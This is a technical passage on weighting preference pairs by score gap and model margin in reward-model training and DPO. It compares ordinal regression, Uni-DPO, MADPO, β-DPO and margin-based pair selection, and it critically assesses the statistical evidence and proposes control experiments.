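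Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The labeller perceives the true difference in reward, $s$, plus random noise, and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. For a grade between the thresholds $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b-s)-\sigma(a-s).$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, mirrored on the negative side, and the true difference is 1. The labeller then answers "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26% and "slightly better" 24%, calls it a tie 20% of the time, and prefers the wrong response 18% of the time. Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards.

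The gradient ties this model to the earlier losses. The push on $s$ works out as

$$\sigma(a-s)+\sigma(b-s)-1,$$

which is zero halfway between the thresholds. A "slightly better" label in the example stops pushing when $s$ reaches 1 and pulls back beyond that, much as a soft label does. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its push is $\sigma(a-s)$, exactly that of an offset loss with $\Delta=a$. Meta's offsets were therefore a reasonable treatment of the top grade. The lower grades lacked a ceiling.

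The thresholds need a penalty on their size. If every training pair already falls in its correct interval, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further, so without a penalty they grow without limit.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on the reward-model benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of twelve comparisons. Ordinal regression with mirrored thresholds had the best average in seven comparisons, one of the older losses did in four, and a different ordinal loss did in the twelfth. Averaged over all twelve, the mirrored version scored 71.1%, scaled Bradley–Terry 69.4%, the offset loss 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%. The advantage is probably real but modest. Each setting was run with only one random seed, and training lasted up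 to eight epochs, long enough for the effect of fixed multipliers to fade.

The model was much better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 test pairs, its predictions were within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% at best for reward models trained with the older losses and fitted with thresholds afterwards.

They also report that the average size of the model's errors fell by 87% compared with plain Bradley–Terry. That figure is less impressive, because rewards have no fixed unit and the penalty on the thresholds shrinks them. Dividing all of a reward model's outputs by eight would reduce its average error by about as much without correcting any errors. The number of errors fell from 433 to 282, which rescaling can't explain.

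Their paper writes out a DPO version, with the model margin in place of $s$, but doesn't test it.

### Choosing among them

The choice depends mainly on what the score gap measures. If it indicates how likely the label is to be right, and training makes only one or two passes, a pair weight is enough and is the easiest to add. With more passes, a soft label is safer, provided the judge's probabilities have been checked against human choices, because the policy will end up matching those probabilities.

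An offset suits reliable labels, where the score gap measures a difference worth enlarging, such as that between a harmful answer and a harmless one. It works poorly with noisy labels, because a positive offset gives every pair a larger gradient than plain DPO would, including the mislabelled pairs. For human grades on a scale of a few levels, learned thresholds are the best-justified option for a reward model, but their use in DPO is still experimental.

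Combining a weight with a soft label counts the same doubt twice. A pair with a weight of 0.4 and a soft label of 0.7 starts with a gradient factor of 0.08, the same as an unweighted pair whose label has a 58% chance of being right.

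## Pairs the model already fits, and the case for weighting small gaps more

A pair weight computed from the score gap stays the same throughout training, even after the policy has learned the pair. Possibly for this reason, Peng and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback using DPO with the quality weight alone. The training loss fell steadily, but the loss on held-out pairs fell at first and then rose. When they added a second weight that shrinks as the policy learns a pair, both losses kept falling.

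These curves don't show that the quality weight caused the overfitting. Peng and colleagues don't report the same curves for plain DPO, which can overfit too, and the quality weight is a mild intervention. The two held-out losses also may not be comparable. If the evaluation used the training loss, the second run's loss includes the new weight, which makes well-learned pairs count for less.

### A large gap may leave nothing to learn

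Peng and colleagues also measured the Spearman correlation between the score gap and the model margin on the held-out pairs. It was 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the two measures rank the pairs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

The score gap describes the two responses, but how much a policy can still learn from them depends on the policy. Suppose a judge scores two pairs, and in each the preferred response gets a 9 and the dispreferred response a 2. In the first pair, the dispreferred response breaks off mid-sentence. A capable policy almost never does this, so it has little to learn from the pair. In the second, the dispreferred response is a fluent proof that misuses a theorem, and the policy may still favour it.

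The low correlation has other possible causes. DPO trains only on which response won, so it doesn't directly train the policy to reproduce the sizes of the judge's gaps, and the scores may be poor. The policy may also already favour the preferred response in a pair with a small margin, because the margin measures change from the reference model, which may have strongly favoured that response from the start.

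*Less is More* (2025), a paper on choosing preference data, also found a weak correlation between margins and score gaps. Some pairs with a large positive margin had a strongly negative score gap. But margins from 1B and 3B Llama models correlated strongly with each other, so random variation in the margins can't be the main cause. A pair with a large gap under one reward model could also be ambiguous under another that did about as well on RewardBench.

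### Uni-DPO's performance weight

Peng and colleagues call their second weight the performance weight. It is based on focal loss, a 2017 method from computer vision that multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In DPO, $p$ is $\sigma(m)$, so the simplest version is

$$w_{\text{focal}} = \sigma(-m)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this weight is 0.125 at a margin of 0 and 0.0017 at a margin of 2.

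The weight depends on the policy, and Peng and colleagues let the gradient flow through it. Unlike in WPO, this does no harm, because the policy can shrink the weight only by raising the margin, which DPO encourages anyway. The gradient factor becomes

$$\sigma(-m)^{\gamma}\big[\sigma(-m)-\gamma\,\sigma(m)\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

It falls from 0.19 at a margin of 0 to 0.0008 at a margin of 2, a factor of about 250. In plain DPO the factor is about 4.

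Training was unstable when Peng and colleagues used this version on Llama3-8B-Base, with frequent spikes in the size of the gradient. They attribute this to the comparison with the reference model. If the reference model already makes the preferred response far more likely than the rejected one, the policy has to widen that difference further before the weight falls.

They made two changes. Length normalisation divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, so that a long response doesn't look unlikely just because it is long. A fixed threshold $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ then replaces the reference model's own difference between the two responses. With $\ell(y)$ for the average log-probability per token under the policy, the final weight is

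$$w_{\text{perf}} = \sigma\big(\tau_{\text{ref}}-\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]\big)^{\gamma}.$$

They set $\gamma$ to 3 in all their experiments, and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ to 0.8 or 1.0 for text and 2.0 for mathematics. Training became much smoother, but they compared the original form only with a version that had both changes, so it isn't clear which one helped. The new weight also differs between pairs even at the first step, when all the margins are still zero, because it depends on which response is more likely under the starting model.

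The invented example below uses $\beta = 2$ and $\tau_{\text{ref}} = 0.8$. The last column multiplies the performance weight by Uni-DPO's quality weight.

| Pair | Score gap | ℓ, preferred | ℓ, dispreferred | Performance weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, learned | 4 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Clear, not learned | 4 | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Tie, not learned | 0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

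The unlearned clear pair counts about 30 times as much as the learned one, although the judge gives both the same quality gap. But the unlearned tie counts about 17 times as much as the learned clear pair. Once the policy has learned the clear pairs, most of the remaining weight goes to ambiguous ones. Pairs with reversed labels are a particular risk because a good policy is slow to learn them, so their performance weight stays high. Only the quality weight can then reduce their influence, and only if the judge's scores show that the label is wrong.

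### Selecting pairs by gap and margin

The same two quantities can decide which pairs to keep. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that earlier studies had success with pairs that have large score gaps and with pairs that have small model margins, but that the two rules often conflict. They subtract the size of the margin from the size of the gap:

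$$M_{AP} = |g| - |m|.$$

The result is high when the gap between the two responses is large according to the judge but small according to the policy. It is low when both gaps are large, because the policy has already learned the pair, and when both are small, because there is little to learn. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on the top 40% of pairs under each rule, and their rule gave the best results for both models.

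Using absolute values protects against some of the reward model's mistakes. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favoured the right one, with a margin of −5.5. Keeping the signs would give this pair a value of 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so it would be among the first pairs selected. Using absolute values reduces it to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the reward model's labels more often on the top 10% of pairs selected with absolute values than on the top 10% selected with signed values.

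This protection has a drawback. $M_{AP}$ treats a pair that the policy confidently orders against the label like one that it confidently orders with the label, so the policy's real mistakes drop out along with the judge's. Uni-DPO's performance weight would instead stay close to its maximum for a pair confidently ordered against the label.

The subtraction also assumes that the judge's points and the policy's margin are in the same units. In practice, $\beta$ sets the conversion between them. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the score gap, and at very large values it depends only on the margin.

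### The case for small gaps

Other researchers argue that small-gap pairs should have more influence. If one response is plainly bad, the policy can learn to avoid it from a crude cue, such as a missing ending. If both are good, the label helps identify the detail that makes one better, and a capable policy may have no other way to learn that detail. Near-ties also provide the most information per label under Bradley–Terry. The argument gets stronger as models improve, if their sampled responses become closer in quality and most of what they still need to learn involves small differences.

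Obvious pairs can also do harm. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, warns that when labels are unanimous, DPO keeps raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's without limit, which makes the policy overconfident. Labels are most likely to be unanimous when the difference is obvious, so giving those pairs extra weight makes the policy overconfident sooner.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, tested how the gap between the two responses in a pair affects the best $\beta$. They treated about 170,000 human-labelled dialogues from Anthropic as a low-gap dataset. For a high-gap version, they kept the preferred responses and replaced the others with text from a small fine-tuned model, Pythia-2.8B. They trained three Pythia models on each version for one epoch, and GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the preferred ones in the test data. Raising $\beta$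 from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% with low-gap pairs, but a higher $\beta$ helped with high-gap pairs.

This is weak evidence for weighting small gaps more. The dispreferred responses in the high-gap pairs all came from one small model, so the policy could learn to recognise that model's writing, and the effect may have come from the source of the text rather than the size of the gap. The test also compared values of $\beta$ within each dataset, which doesn't show how much weight a small-gap pair should get relative to a large-gap one.

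Wu and colleagues then let $\beta$ vary between batches:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha(\bar m-m_0)\big]\beta_0.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the usual value, $\bar m$ is the batch's average margin, $m_0$ is a running average across batches, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. A batch with small margins gets a smaller $\beta$, so the policy can move further from the reference model. The gap in this formula is usually the policy's own margin, although the experiment that motivated it varied the quality of the responses. Wu and colleagues also sample fewer pairs with extreme margins, because a very large margin suggests that the policy would learn little from the pair, and a strongly negative one suggests a possible labelling error.

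Rho objects that a single batch can mix clear and close pairs. The formula can also make $\beta$ negative, which would train the policy towards the dispreferred responses. This happens when the batch average falls more than $1/\alpha$ below the running average. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, that is a drop of about 1.7, which should be rare in a batch of 64 pairs unless the margins vary widely.

### How MADPO weights a pair

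Rho's alternative, Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO), gives each pair its own weight. It first trains a reward model on the preference data and takes the score gap $g$ from it. A coefficient then determines whether to exaggerate the gap or shrink it:

$$c(g) = c_{\min}+\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|g|-\tau)}}.$$

The coefficient is highest at a tie, equals 1 when the gap reaches the threshold $\tau$, and approaches $c_{\min}$ for very large gaps. The sharpness $\lambda$ controls how abruptly it changes. The pair weight is

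$$w(g)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(c(g)\,g\big)\,/\,\sigma(g) & \text{if } g>-\tau,\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } g\le-\tau.\end{cases}$$

The ratio makes the labels behave as if the true gap were $c(g)\,g$ instead of $g$. The second line is a safeguard for labels that conflict strongly with the reward model.

The table uses an illustrative maximum of 2, minimum of 0.5, threshold of 2 and sharpness of 1. The last column gives the margin that minimises the loss when labels for the same comparison conflict at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In plain DPO, that margin would equal the gap.

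| Size of gap | Coefficient | Weight, reward model agrees with label | Weight, reward model opposes label | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 3.93 |

When the label matches the reward model's ranking, MADPO gives a pair with a gap of 1 only 17% more weight than a pair with a gap of 4. Much of MADPO's effect comes from giving less weight to labels that contradict that ranking. At a gap of 1, the best margin rises by 0.36, and about three quarters of that rise comes from cutting the weight of those labels to 0.76.

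Stronger settings make the imbalance larger. An agreeing label cannot get a weight above 2, because $\sigma(g)$ is at least 0.5, but an opposed label's weight can fall almost to zero. If the coefficient is 4 at a gap of 1, an agreeing label gets 1.34 and an opposed one 0.07. The best margin is then 4, so the policy learns a 98% preference where only 73% of people would agree. In this case MADPO brings out subtle preferences, as it is meant to, mainly by giving opposed labels on close pairs almost no weight. That can help if the reward model is right, but it also makes the policy overconfident about near-ties.

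The safeguard is necessary for stability. Without it, the weight in the example would be 4.7 at a gap of −4 and about 53 at a gap of −8. But it gives a pair with a reward-model gap of −4 more weight than one with a gap of −1, even though the first pair's label is more likely to be reversed. Uni-DPO's quality weight is 0.06 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

The safeguard also cancels most of the damping on clear pairs. At a gap of 4, the coefficient is meant to give a margin of 2.38, but the opposed labels keep their full weight and the best margin is 3.93. The best margin equals $c(g)\,g$ only below the threshold, although Rho states that it does for every pair. Above the threshold, damping can lower the best margin by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the settings.

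### MADPO on summarisation

Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using 97,712 human-labelled pairs. The reward model and the policies all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training lasted one epoch. The policies then summarised 1,000 held-out posts at five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash compared the summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The results are net win rates, the share of wins minus the share of losses. One baseline, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), trains the policy towards the same fixed margin on every pair.

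| Comparison | Net win rate, range over temperatures |
|---|---|
| MADPO against IPO | 64.8% to 68.0% |
| MADPO against plain DPO | 30.9% to 35.0% |
| MADPO against β-DPO | 2.2% to 11.3% |
| Plain DPO against starting model | 42.0% to 44.9% |
| MADPO, damping only, against starting model | 48.3% to 52.4% |
| MADPO, amplification only, against starting model | 80.0% to 83.0% |

MADPO's advantage over plain DPO is large and consistent, but its advantage over β-DPO is less certain because the standard error of a net win rate from 1,000 comparisons can be as high as 3.2 points. Full MADPO and the amplification-only version were about equal at temperatures of 0.25 and above. At temperature 0, where the policy always picks the most likely next token, the full version led by 5.2 points, a borderline difference.

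Rho concludes from the ablation that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most. But the amplification-only version keeps every weight used below the threshold, including the reduced weights for labels the reward model disagrees with. The gain could therefore come from the extra weight on small gaps, from the reduced weight on those labels, or from both. A version that leaves agreeing labels at 1 and reduces only the opposed ones would separate the two effects.

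The choice of $\beta$ also complicates the comparison. In a separate test with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and temperature 0, MADPO's net win rate against the starting model rose from 39.0% to 58.7% as the maximum coefficient increased from 2 to 6. The 58.7% is still more than 20 points below the amplification-only result in the table, for which Rho tuned $\beta$ over only three values, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Since amplification acts much like a lower $\beta$, plain DPO with a value below 0.01 might close part of its gap with MADPO.

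In a stress test, Rho turned off gradient clipping and reversed the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all chosen from those with a gap above 7. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the safeguard but closely followed plain DPO's with it. The formula predicts this match because the threshold was also 7, so every reversed pair got a weight of 1. The safeguard kept training stable in this test, but the policy still learned from the reversed labels at full strength.

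Rho acknowledges that the results cover one model family and one task, and doesn't claim that MADPO is better in general.

### Wrong labels or fine distinctions

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of gap. β-DPO and Uni-DPO's performance weight both train harder on pairs with a small model margin, because the policy hasn't learned them yet. The remaining dispute is about pairs with a small score gap. Extra weight on these pairs trains the policy on noise if their labels are mostly wrong or random, but a low weight discards useful information if the labels record a fine distinction that barely affects the judge's scores. HelpSteer2 suggests that both kinds are common, since its annotators consistently preferred one response in nearly half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

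Relabelling could settle the question for a particular dataset. A developer could sample 300 small-gap pairs and 300 large-gap pairs and have seven new annotators judge each pair without seeing the scores or the original label. The responses in each pair should appear in random order, and annotators should be able to declare a tie and should judge some pairs again a few days later.

| New labels on a small-gap pair | Likely explanation | Treatment |
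|---|---|---|
| Evenly split, with many ties | No real difference | Low weight |
| Mostly agree with the original label | Fine distinction | Full weight or more |
| Mostly agree on the other response | Original label wrong | Swap the responses |
| Split, but annotators repeat their own choices | Difference in taste | Depends on whom the policy should please |

Seven labels can't classify every pair reliably. If the annotators all choose at random without declaring ties, one pair in eight still splits 6–1 or 7–0. The average over the sample is more informative. Let $a$ be the share of new labels, ignoring ties, that match the original. If old and new labels are independently wrong with the same probability $e$, then $a = (1-e)^2+e^2$, which gives

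$$1-2e = \sqrt{2a-1}.$$

A match rate of 68% implies a weight of 0.6, while 52% implies 0.2. The developer could also give half of the small-gap pairs to subject experts with more time. If the experts agree with each other much more often than the original labellers did, those labellers missed real differences.

Small-gap pairs might teach the policy little even when their labels are correct. To check, the developer could relabel enough pairs to train on, then use the majority labels to train two otherwise identical policies, one on small-gap pairs and the other on the same number of large-gap pairs. If the policy trained on small-gap pairs improves more, relabelling such pairs is better than giving them a low weight. If it improves less, a low weight makes sense even when the labels are correct.

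## Testing whether the weights help

The direct way to test a pair weight is to train the same policy with and without it and compare the results. Few published experiments isolate the weight's effect this way, because methods that use score-based weights usually change other parts of the loss too. The experiments below also used models released in 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

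### Uni-DPO's results

Uni-DPO's full loss differs from plain DPO in four ways. It has the quality weight and the performance weight, it divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and it adds a likelihood term that makes good preferred responses more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w_{\text{qual}}\,w_{\text{perf}}\log\sigma(m) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}.$$

Peng and colleagues compared it with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. They used the same training pairs for every method. One of the main benchmarks was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of length. The table gives this figure first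 and the Arena-Hard win rate second, both in per cent.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Base | 15.5 / 15.9 | 19.4 / 23.4 | 23.8 / 23.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.7 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 | 47.2 / 37.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | – | 53.2 / 59.1 | 54.7 / 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 20.9 / 39.5 | 25.8 / 43.5 |

Uni-DPO leads throughout the table, though by only half a point on Arena-Hard for the base model. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a minimum word count, it trailed DPO on the base model, 38.1% to 40.5% under strict checking.

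On eight math benchmarks, Uni-DPO raised the average score from SimPO's 45.7% to 49.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 53.7% to 56.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The average counts every benchmark equally regardless of size, so a few problems on a small benchmark can noticeably change it. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and four more correct answers there account for about 40% of the larger model's gain. For the smaller model, six more correct answers across AMC and AIME 2024 account for more than half of the gain. Uni-DPO also scored highest on all ten benchmarks used to test a small image-and-text model.

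### Removing the quality weight

To find out what each part contributed, Peng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time from the two Llama models. These are the scores with and without the quality weight. (SedarEval has 1,000 questions, each graded against its own rubric.)

| Benchmark | Base, with | Base, without | Instruct, with | Instruct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 23.8 | 19.7 | 47.2 | 44.7 |
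| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.5 | 15.9 | 44.2 | 41.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 23.9 | 22.8 | 37.3 | 36.1 |
| IFEval, strict | 38.1 | 39.4 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| IFEval, loose | 47.9 | 44.5 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| SedarEval | 38.5 | 37.4 | 46.3 | 44.9 |

Ten of the twelve scores are lower without the weight, and the other two, strict IFEval for each model, are slightly higher. But the twelve scores come from only two pairs of training runs, so they aren't independent of each other.

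Each difference has to be judged against its standard error. The standard errors that Peng and colleagues publish for AlpacaEval are for the raw win rate. Tsai and colleagues explain that the benchmark's own error figure for the length-controlled win rate measures only how well the regression fits, not how much the result would change with different prompts. The raw win rates are therefore the ones to use.

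For the base model they are 20.5% and 15.9%. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/805}$, which gives 1.42 points for the first and 1.29 for the second. (The published figure for the full method is 1.43. There is none for the version without the weight.) If the two evaluations were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{1.42^2+1.29^2} = 1.92 \text{ points}.$$

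The difference of 4.6 points is 2.4 times its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.4. This would usually count as evidence of an effect. Because both models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would probably give a narrower interval, but that comparison requires the individual verdicts.

The interval accounts only for the choice of prompts. A second training run with a different random seed would give a different policy and a different score, and Peng and colleagues report only one seed, 42. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference rises to $\sqrt{1.92^2+1.5^2+1.5^2}=2.86$, and the 4.6-point difference is only 1.6 standard errors.

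The other differences are weaker still. For the Instruct model, the raw AlpacaEval difference of 3.2 points is 1.3 standard errors, before allowing for variation between seeds. On Arena-Hard, both scores without the weight lie inside the published 95% intervals for the full method. Strict IFEval scores rise without the weight, but by well under one standard error, so the rises aren't evidence that the weight does harm.

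### A rough measure of run-to-run variation

Another ablation in the same paper helps to show how much scores vary between nearly identical training runs. Peng and colleagues trained five versions of each Llama model that differ only in the added likelihood term. One has the full term, three drop one or both of the conditions that switch it on, and one omits the term. The term's coefficient for text is only 0.001. For the clear but unlearned pair in the earlier example, the preference loss initially pushes up the preferred response several hundred times as hard as a term with that coefficient would, so the five runs should give similar scores.

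| | Five versions, range | Without the quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | 22.4–24.7 | 19.7 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 20.2–25.7 | 22.8 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | 46.0–47.2 | 44.7 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 37.0–38.6 | 36.1 |

On AlpacaEval, both models scored lower without the quality weight than with any of the five versions, which makes a real benefit more likely. On Arena-Hard, the base model's score without the weight falls in the middle of the five versions' range, and a nearly irrelevant change moved the score by up to 5.5 points.

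The full Instruct model also scores highest of its five versions on AlpacaEval. The five average 46.4, so 1.7 points may be a fairer estimate of the weight's contribution than the 2.5 in the ablation. Even these five runs don't fully measure the variation, because they aren't true repeats and may all share one seed.

### What the ablation leaves in

The version without the quality weight still uses the judge's scores. It applies the likelihood term only if the policy now gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does and the judge's score for that response is above a threshold, as the weighted version does. For text, the threshold probably makes little difference. Dropping it raised the base model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 0.9 and lowered its Arena-Hard score by 3.7, which looks more like noise than an effect of such a small term. In mathematics,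 the likelihood term's coefficient is 0.2, so the threshold could matter much more, but the ablations cover only text.

Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the code against the formula. Once the policy gives a preferred response a higher probability than the reference model does, the likelihood term in the formula becomes zero, but in the published pseudocode it changes sign and pushes that probability back down.

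The performance weight also stays in. It may make the quality weight look more useful than it would be in plain DPO, because it leaves more ambiguous and mislabelled pairs for the quality weight to suppress.

Peng and colleagues trained DPO with the quality weight alone, but for that run they report only the loss curves discussed earlier, not benchmark scores. The nearest benchmark result is for Uni-DPO without the performance weight, which scored 22.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval for the base model, compared with 15.5 for plain DPO, but that version also includes length normalisation and the likelihood term. Removing length normalisation cut the base model's score to 5.2, about the same as before preference training, but hardly changed the Instruct model's. Isolating the effect of the quality weight requires two runs with length normalisation and neither weight, one with the likelihood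 term and one without it.

### Three losses on the same human labels

The cleanest comparison is between reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with the regular Bradley–Terry loss, the margin loss and the scaled loss. They trained with each loss twice, starting once from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and once from a version that already predicted helpfulness ratings. They scored the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

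| Start | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | Regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scratch | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scratch | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings model | Regular | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Ratings model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

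The scaled loss beat the regular one by 1.2 points when training started from scratch and by 1.0 when it started from the ratings model. The standard error of each difference is roughly 0.8, based on the number of tasks in each category and assuming the evaluations are independent, so neither result is conclusive on its own. Their agreement strengthens the evidence only slightly because the two comparisons share the same data and test.

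The scaled loss improved on the regular loss by more in Chat-Hard than in any other category, by 3.2 points from scratch and 2.8 starting from the ratings model. This is relevant to the argument for small gaps because Chat-Hard requires the reward model to tell a great response from a merely good one, and a loss that gives slight preferences relatively little weight might be expected to do badly at that. Clear pairs may teach a reward model something that also helps with close ones, but the category is small, so this is weak evidence.

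NVIDIA then used the scaled loss with its next dataset, HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues cite the earlier comparison as their reason, and their results compare training datasets rather than losses, so this later use adds no new evidence for the scaled loss.

They also stopped using RewardBench. The best reward models score above 95% on it, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and in some tasks the formatting gives away the correct answer. In the mathematics tasks, for example, the correct answer often appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under a heading. Afsharrad and colleagues, who also used a newer benchmark, found that the scaled loss performed only slightly better than the offset loss.

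None of this tests a policy trained with DPO. The weights also came from several human grades per pair, which are probably more reliable than the gap between two scores from a single model.

### Raising the minimum gap

Requiring a minimum score gap gives each pair a weight of 1 or 0, so varying the minimum tests a crude form of weighting. Tsai and colleagues did this with Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeats DPO on fresh pairs. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes several answers to each prompt in a different third of the set. GPT-4o scores those answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. The model is then trained on pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least the minimum. The table shows win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's prompts.

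| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score, preferred / dispreferred | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.8 / 3.7 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.8 / 3.4 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.8 / 2.0 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.8 / 1.4 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 6.0 / 0.9 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

Every setting improved on the starting model, which scored 31.7% under length control, but the differences between settings are small enough to be noise. Each raw win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so five independent evaluations of equally good models would typically span about 4 points. The five raw win rates here span 2.6 points.

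About 1% of the pairs did as well as all of them, but the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because the number of pairs and the number of updates change with it. With 32 pairs per update, 1,815 pairs give only about 57 updates, compared with more than 4,600 for the loosest setting. Clearer pairs could have helped while the smaller dataset hurt, leaving the score unchanged. Or the model may learn most of what it can from any 1,815 pairs. Training on a random 1,815 of the 148,764 pairs would show which explanation is right.

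The sweep also has no unfiltered run, as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge. Its loosest setting, a minimum gap of 1, would by itself exclude only ties on a whole-number scale. But in the main runs a preferred response also had to score at least 5, and the averages in the table suggest that the sweep used a similar rule. If so, even the loosest setting left out pairs of weak responses, such as one scored 4 and one scored 2. Tsai and colleagues note that the inventors of the method compared filtering with training on every pair and found that filtering helped.

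Differences between training pipelines had a larger effect than the minimum gap. With the minimum gap set to 2 in both, the pipeline used for the other ablations reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.9%, 6.2 points higher than the pipeline used for the sweep. Each result came from a single run, and GPT-4o supplied the scores, some of the preferred responses, the opposing answers and the verdicts.

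### Control runs

A better test would keep the pairs and the training code fixed and change only the weights. The table lists the runs to compare with the real weights. Each run's weights are normalised to the same average.

| Run | Weights | If it does as well as the real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 for every pair | The weighting has no measurable benefit |
| Shuffled | The real weights, assigned to pairs at random | The scores add nothing useful |
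| Hard filter | Equal above a minimum gap, 0 below it | A simple threshold is enough |
| Reversed | The largest weights on the smallest gaps | It doesn't matter which pairs get more weight |

The uniform run has to keep every other part of the method, such as length normalisation or an added likelihood term. Comparing the weighted method with a standard DPO baseline would have the same problem as Uni-DPO's main results.

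Shuffling the weights across pairs is the most informative control and is easy to set up. It preserves the average weight, the spread and the effective sample size, and breaks only the link between a pair's weight and its score gap. If the shuffled weights beat uniform ones, the benefit is unrelated to quality and may come from a side effect on the optimizer. If they do worse than uniform ones, the difference shows how much relying on fewer pairs hurts performance.

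Two variations on shuffling test narrower questions. Many judges give longer responses higher scores, so the weights may mostly favour pairs in which the preferred response is longer. Shuffling the weights only among pairs with a similar difference in length preserves most of that tendency. If the real weights still perform better, length doesn't explain the gain. The other keeps the weights fixed for pairs in which the judge contradicts the label and shuffles the rest. This separates the benefit of catching reversed labels from the benefit of grading the remaining pairs, two effects that MADPO's ablation didn't separate.

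A hard filter leaves fewer pairs to train on, so the test needs a control run on a random subset of the same size, with the same number of updates. If the control does as well, filtering by the score gap did not select better pairs than random choice.

For the reversed run, the developer ranks the pairs by gap and assigns the same weights in the opposite order. If close pairs are mostly noise, the real weights should beat the shuffled ones, and the shuffled ones should beat the reversed ones. If the reversed weights did best and the real weights did worst, that would support giving small gaps more weight.

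The weights have to vary enough between pairs for any of these differences to show. When every gap is positive, Uni-DPO's sigmoid varies so little that shuffling its weights has little effect. A null result with that function wouldn't rule out a benefit from a steeper one, so the test should include a function that falls to zero at a tie.

### Seeds, tuning and the evaluator

The number of seeds depends on how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is $s$ points and the smallest difference worth detecting is $\delta$, each version needs about

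$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. To detect 2 points, that means four seeds if $s$ is 1 and nine if $s$ is 1.5. A few uniform runs, made first, give an estimate of $s$. Each seed should change the order of the pairs and, for the shuffled run, the assignment of the weights.

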